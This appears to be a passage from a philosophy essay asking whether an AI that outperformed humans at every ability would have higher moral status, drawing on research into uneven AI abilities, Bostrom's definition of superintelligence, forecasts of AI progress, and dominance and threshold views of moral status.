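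The approach works best when claims don't conflict, or when they conflict over the same kind of thing. If an AI and a woman both want to use a laboratory next month, we can compare their two projects. It also works when one claim is clearly more urgent. If a power cut leaves enough electricity either to run a patient's ventilator or to stop an AI from losing a week's work, the patient should get it, because we only have to compare the losses and a life is worth more than a week's work.

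But suppose the electricity can save either the patient or the AI itself. The AI would lose its plans for the next 5,000 years. The patient would lose fewer plans, but she would also lose her marriage, her friends and her sense of how her life was going. To decide which loss is greater, we need to know how much planning is worth compared with love, so we again have to choose between adding, multiplying and the other rules. With the same scores, these rules could disagree about who would lose more, just as they disagreed about moral status.

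Always favouring whoever has more at stake would give nobody a higher status, but it would let a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously from harming others, win every conflict. Schwitzgebel discusses this well-known problem for moral theories that try to produce the greatest total benefit.

Rights could protect people from the monster because they forbid harming someone merely to benefit someone else. They don't settle the ventilator case, where the patient and the AI need the same electricity to survive and neither has attacked the other. The hospital could toss a coin to avoid comparing the value of planning with the value of love, but giving the two an equal chance of survival treats their claims as equal, which is part of what is in dispute.

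## Would an AI that surpassed people at everything settle the matter?

The choice between adding, multiplying and the other rules matters only while an AI is ahead of people on some abilities and behind on others. A defender of the reversed argument can reply that this is temporary. Companies have fixed one famous weakness after another, and if they keep going, some AI will eventually be better than people at everything. It would then come out ahead under any sensible weighting.

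The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of such a system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his definition, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

Recent history supports the defender. In spring 2026 ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at its ARC-AGI-3 games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, both models scored below 1%, partly because they mistook unfamiliar games for ones like Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. By September GPT-6 Astra was doing far better, even in the standard setup, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the spring results that models trained on existing data can't cope with anything new.

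Whether the remaining weaknesses will disappear as well depends on what causes them.

### Why are AI abilities uneven?

One explanation is that companies train some abilities much harder than others. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt. According to Karpathy, as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, code and mathematics improve fastest because they are easy to check, while good writing and good advice have no clear test. If he is right, abilities that are hard to check will lag until someone finds a way to check them.

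Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical version. Training consists of many small changes to a model, each meant to reduce its errors. They define an ability's share of the training pressure at each step as:

share of ability i = size of the step's effect on i / total size of its effects on all abilities

One paper defines the pressure on an ability as its share of the total improvement from a training step. If a step improves coding by 8 units, planning by 1 and social judgement by 1, coding gets 80% of the pressure. The paper measures unevenness by the variance of the total gains across abilities, which is zero if all abilities improve equally. It proves that concentrated pressure leads to uneven gains, and that with a fixed amount of training, more pressure on one ability leaves less for the others. The loss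 to the others is smaller if the abilities share some underlying skill, because training one then also improves the others.

Shu and Wei predict that larger models with the same narrow training goal will get better overall but stay uneven, and that adding goals for neglected abilities will improve those abilities. They haven't tested this on real models. Their main theorem is less surprising than it sounds, since they assume abilities grow roughly in proportion to the pressure on them.

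Even if AI abilities stay uneven, people might not stay ahead at anything. Suppose an AI starts from zero and gains 8, 1 and 1 on three abilities, and a person has 7 on each. The person is ahead on two. If ten times as much training produced gains of 80, 10 and 10, the AI would be just as lopsided but ahead on all three.

Mineault and colleagues blame the training data for these weaknesses. People monitor their own thinking in private, have a particular insight only once, and do much of their socialising where nobody records it, so these abilities leave few traces online. Mineault and colleagues predict that models will stay weak at them until researchers record thinking itself, for example by tracking people's eyes, scanning their brains or asking them to think aloud. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone, but accept that ordinary AI research might close the gap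 sooner.

The most interesting evidence concerns how success rates fall as tasks get longer. A system with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work would finish tasks of a given length 80% of the time if they were about 0.32 times as long as those it finished half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). This ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, so people's chances of success fall much more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that models finish half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed.

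Mineault and colleagues infer that people recover from mistakes in ways that models still don't. But the success rate of the people in these data had already fallen to 50% on tasks of about 90 minutes, perhaps partly because some gave up. Mythos was therefore ahead of them at both success rates, even though its chances of success fell faster as tasks got longer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that AI systems have a very different architecture from brains, a cause of uneven abilities that better data might not remove. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in different groups of animals, giving them different tools that suit different conditions. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as the architectures differ, even over machines that excel at the work graduate students and professors value. They think a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities is much more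 likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything.

However, a difference in how two things work doesn't always give each an advantage over the other. A pigeon can land on a window ledge and an airliner can't, but a pocket calculator works nothing like a brain and still beats people at every sum that fits on its screen.

### A model that can solve only hard puzzles

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, produced an extreme case of unevenness in a single skill. The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides the tiles until the numbers are in order.

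Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a string of symbols, with sixteen for the starting board, one for each tile moved and a full stop at the end. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained a language model from scratch to predict the next symbol.

On 3,000 new boards, the model made exactly the same moves as the program 2,996 times. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

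This happens because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million boards probably included none. A child would usually learn the easy boards first, but the model had almost certainly never seen a sentence that began with a nearly solved board, even though every solution in its training data passed through such boards.

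On this account, models are weak wherever their training data are thin. Adding easy boards to the data would presumably fix this weakness, though extra training may not fix every weakness completely. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers trained a network on a task that depended on a simpler one, which was adding up numbers from a board of records. The network learned the simpler task patchily. When they trained it directly on the sums, it got them largely but not exactly right.

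Bhatia's puzzle also shows how hard it would be to confirm that an AI surpasses people at everything. His 3,000 random boards did not reveal that the model would fail on the easiest ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a system can be very good on average and still have local failures that its users can't easily find. Even if an AI had a high average, someone would therefore still have to search for exceptions.

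### Deep and contingent worlds

Whether AI will surpass people even at tasks it wasn't trained on depends on how well training carries over between tasks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, based on its two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every score, while in a "contingent" world, companies have to work on each ability separately.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models trained only on predicting the next word in ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

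Companies' current spending on specialised training exercises for particular industries looks like evidence for a contingent world, though they might spend the money even if the training carried over well. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no model has trained on and checking whether a model's general ability predicts its score. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

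Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many abilities companies can add. In practice, though, companies have to pay for each improvement, so progress would last only as long as the investment.

In a contingent world, then, AI might surpass people at everything that somebody will pay for. Customers want better planning, but few want software that cares about its own future, and developers might prefer not to build it. The abilities that several philosophers connect with moral status could therefore be among the last to appear. In a deep world, these abilities might appear even if nobody asked for them.

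### Forecasts

The study that scored AI models and people on four axes also includes forecasts, which extend the trend of the previous year and a half. On abstract puzzles, the researchers expected the best models to reach the level of domain experts by spring 2027 and to pass top performers by mid-2028. On long tasks, they expected models to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.

These dates assume that progress doesn't slow down, and the researchers' 95% ranges extend years beyond them. In their alternative solution, the best models are still below the average person on puzzles. That has become harder to believe since GPT-6.2 overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2. Even the main forecast may be too slow.

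Chilson and Schwitzgebel could be right about lasting human advantages even if all these forecasts come true. An AI that surpassed every group of people on the puzzle and long-task tests would be better at those kinds of task, but a person might still be better at loading a dishwasher.

### Better at everything on which list?

Suppose an AI scores 20 for planning, 10 for self-understanding and 10 for caring relationships, and an adult human again scores 7 for each. Then the AI dominates the human. If we add dishwasher loading to the list, and the AI scores 1 and the human 7, the AI no longer dominates the human, though neither has changed. Whether one being dominates another depends on which dimensions are on the list.

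An unrestricted list makes dominance impossible because it includes environments such as a locked room whose door opens only for someone who does what the person would do and the AI wouldn't. Leike and Hutter's proof relies on environments like this one. Similar environments prevent people from dominating frogs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, but that alone doesn't rule out dominance, because a person might fail everywhere the AI does and in other places too.

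Bostrom's definition avoids this by referring only to "virtually all" domains, and only to those "of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so superintelligence doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose an AI scores 100 in every domain but one, where it scores zero, and a person scores 50 in all the others and 100 in that one. If the exceptional domain has weight w, their averages are:

AI: 100(1 − w)

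Person: 50(1 − w) + 100w = 50 + 50w

The AI leads if w, the weight given to the exception, is less than one third. Nobody would give that much weight to loading dishwashers, but many people would give it to the ability to feel anything.

The phrase "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest. For the reversed argument, the list has to include what matters morally, which may differ greatly from what an employer or a general cares about. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) counted an intellect as superintelligent only if it far outdid the cleverest people at nearly everything, including social skills and wisdom, but explicitly left open whether it would be conscious. If consciousness matters morally, an unconscious superintelligence wouldn't dominate even a newborn baby, which is conscious.

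Bostrom also explains why the scientific community isn't a superintelligence. It can do things that no individual can, but it isn't a single intellect, and you can't have a real-time conversation with it. Nobody thinks it has a higher moral status than a scientist, so greater ability isn't always a reason for higher status.

Critics of the reversed argument need a reason for each ability they add to the list. If they add the ability to feel hungry, they need to explain why it matters, since a woman who never feels hungry has the same status as anyone else. Defenders of the argument also have to justify what they leave out, because a list that omits feeling is much easier for an AI to top.

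### What dominance would establish

Suppose an AI dominates an adult human on the correct list of abilities. On the degree view, the AI then has a higher moral status than that human, however the abilities are weighted. This is the strongest case for the reversed argument, and unevenness is no objection to it. But to have a higher moral status than all humans, the AI would have to dominate every one of them, including the kindest person alive.

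Dominance doesn't show how much higher the AI's status is. Suppose the AI scores 8 on each of the three abilities and the human scores 7. McMahan roughly estimated that killing one innocent person would be justified if it saved a thousand lives. If protection rose in proportion to status, killing the AI would require saving about 1,143 people if we add the scores (24 against 21), but about 1,493 if we multiply them (512 against 343). So even when every rule for combining scores gives the same order, people deciding how many humans to sacrifice would still need to choose a rule.

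On a threshold view with a single threshold, an AI that dominates a human has full status if the human does, because it is at least as good on every relevant ability and so must also reach the threshold. That would matter a great deal for how people should treat the AI, but it wouldn't give the AI higher status than them, however large its lead.

If there is a second threshold, as Agar suspects, the AI might have higher status, but dominating people on every ability would not be enough to show that it does. An AI that scores 8 on every ability dominates a human who scores 7, but both could be far below a second threshold at 500.
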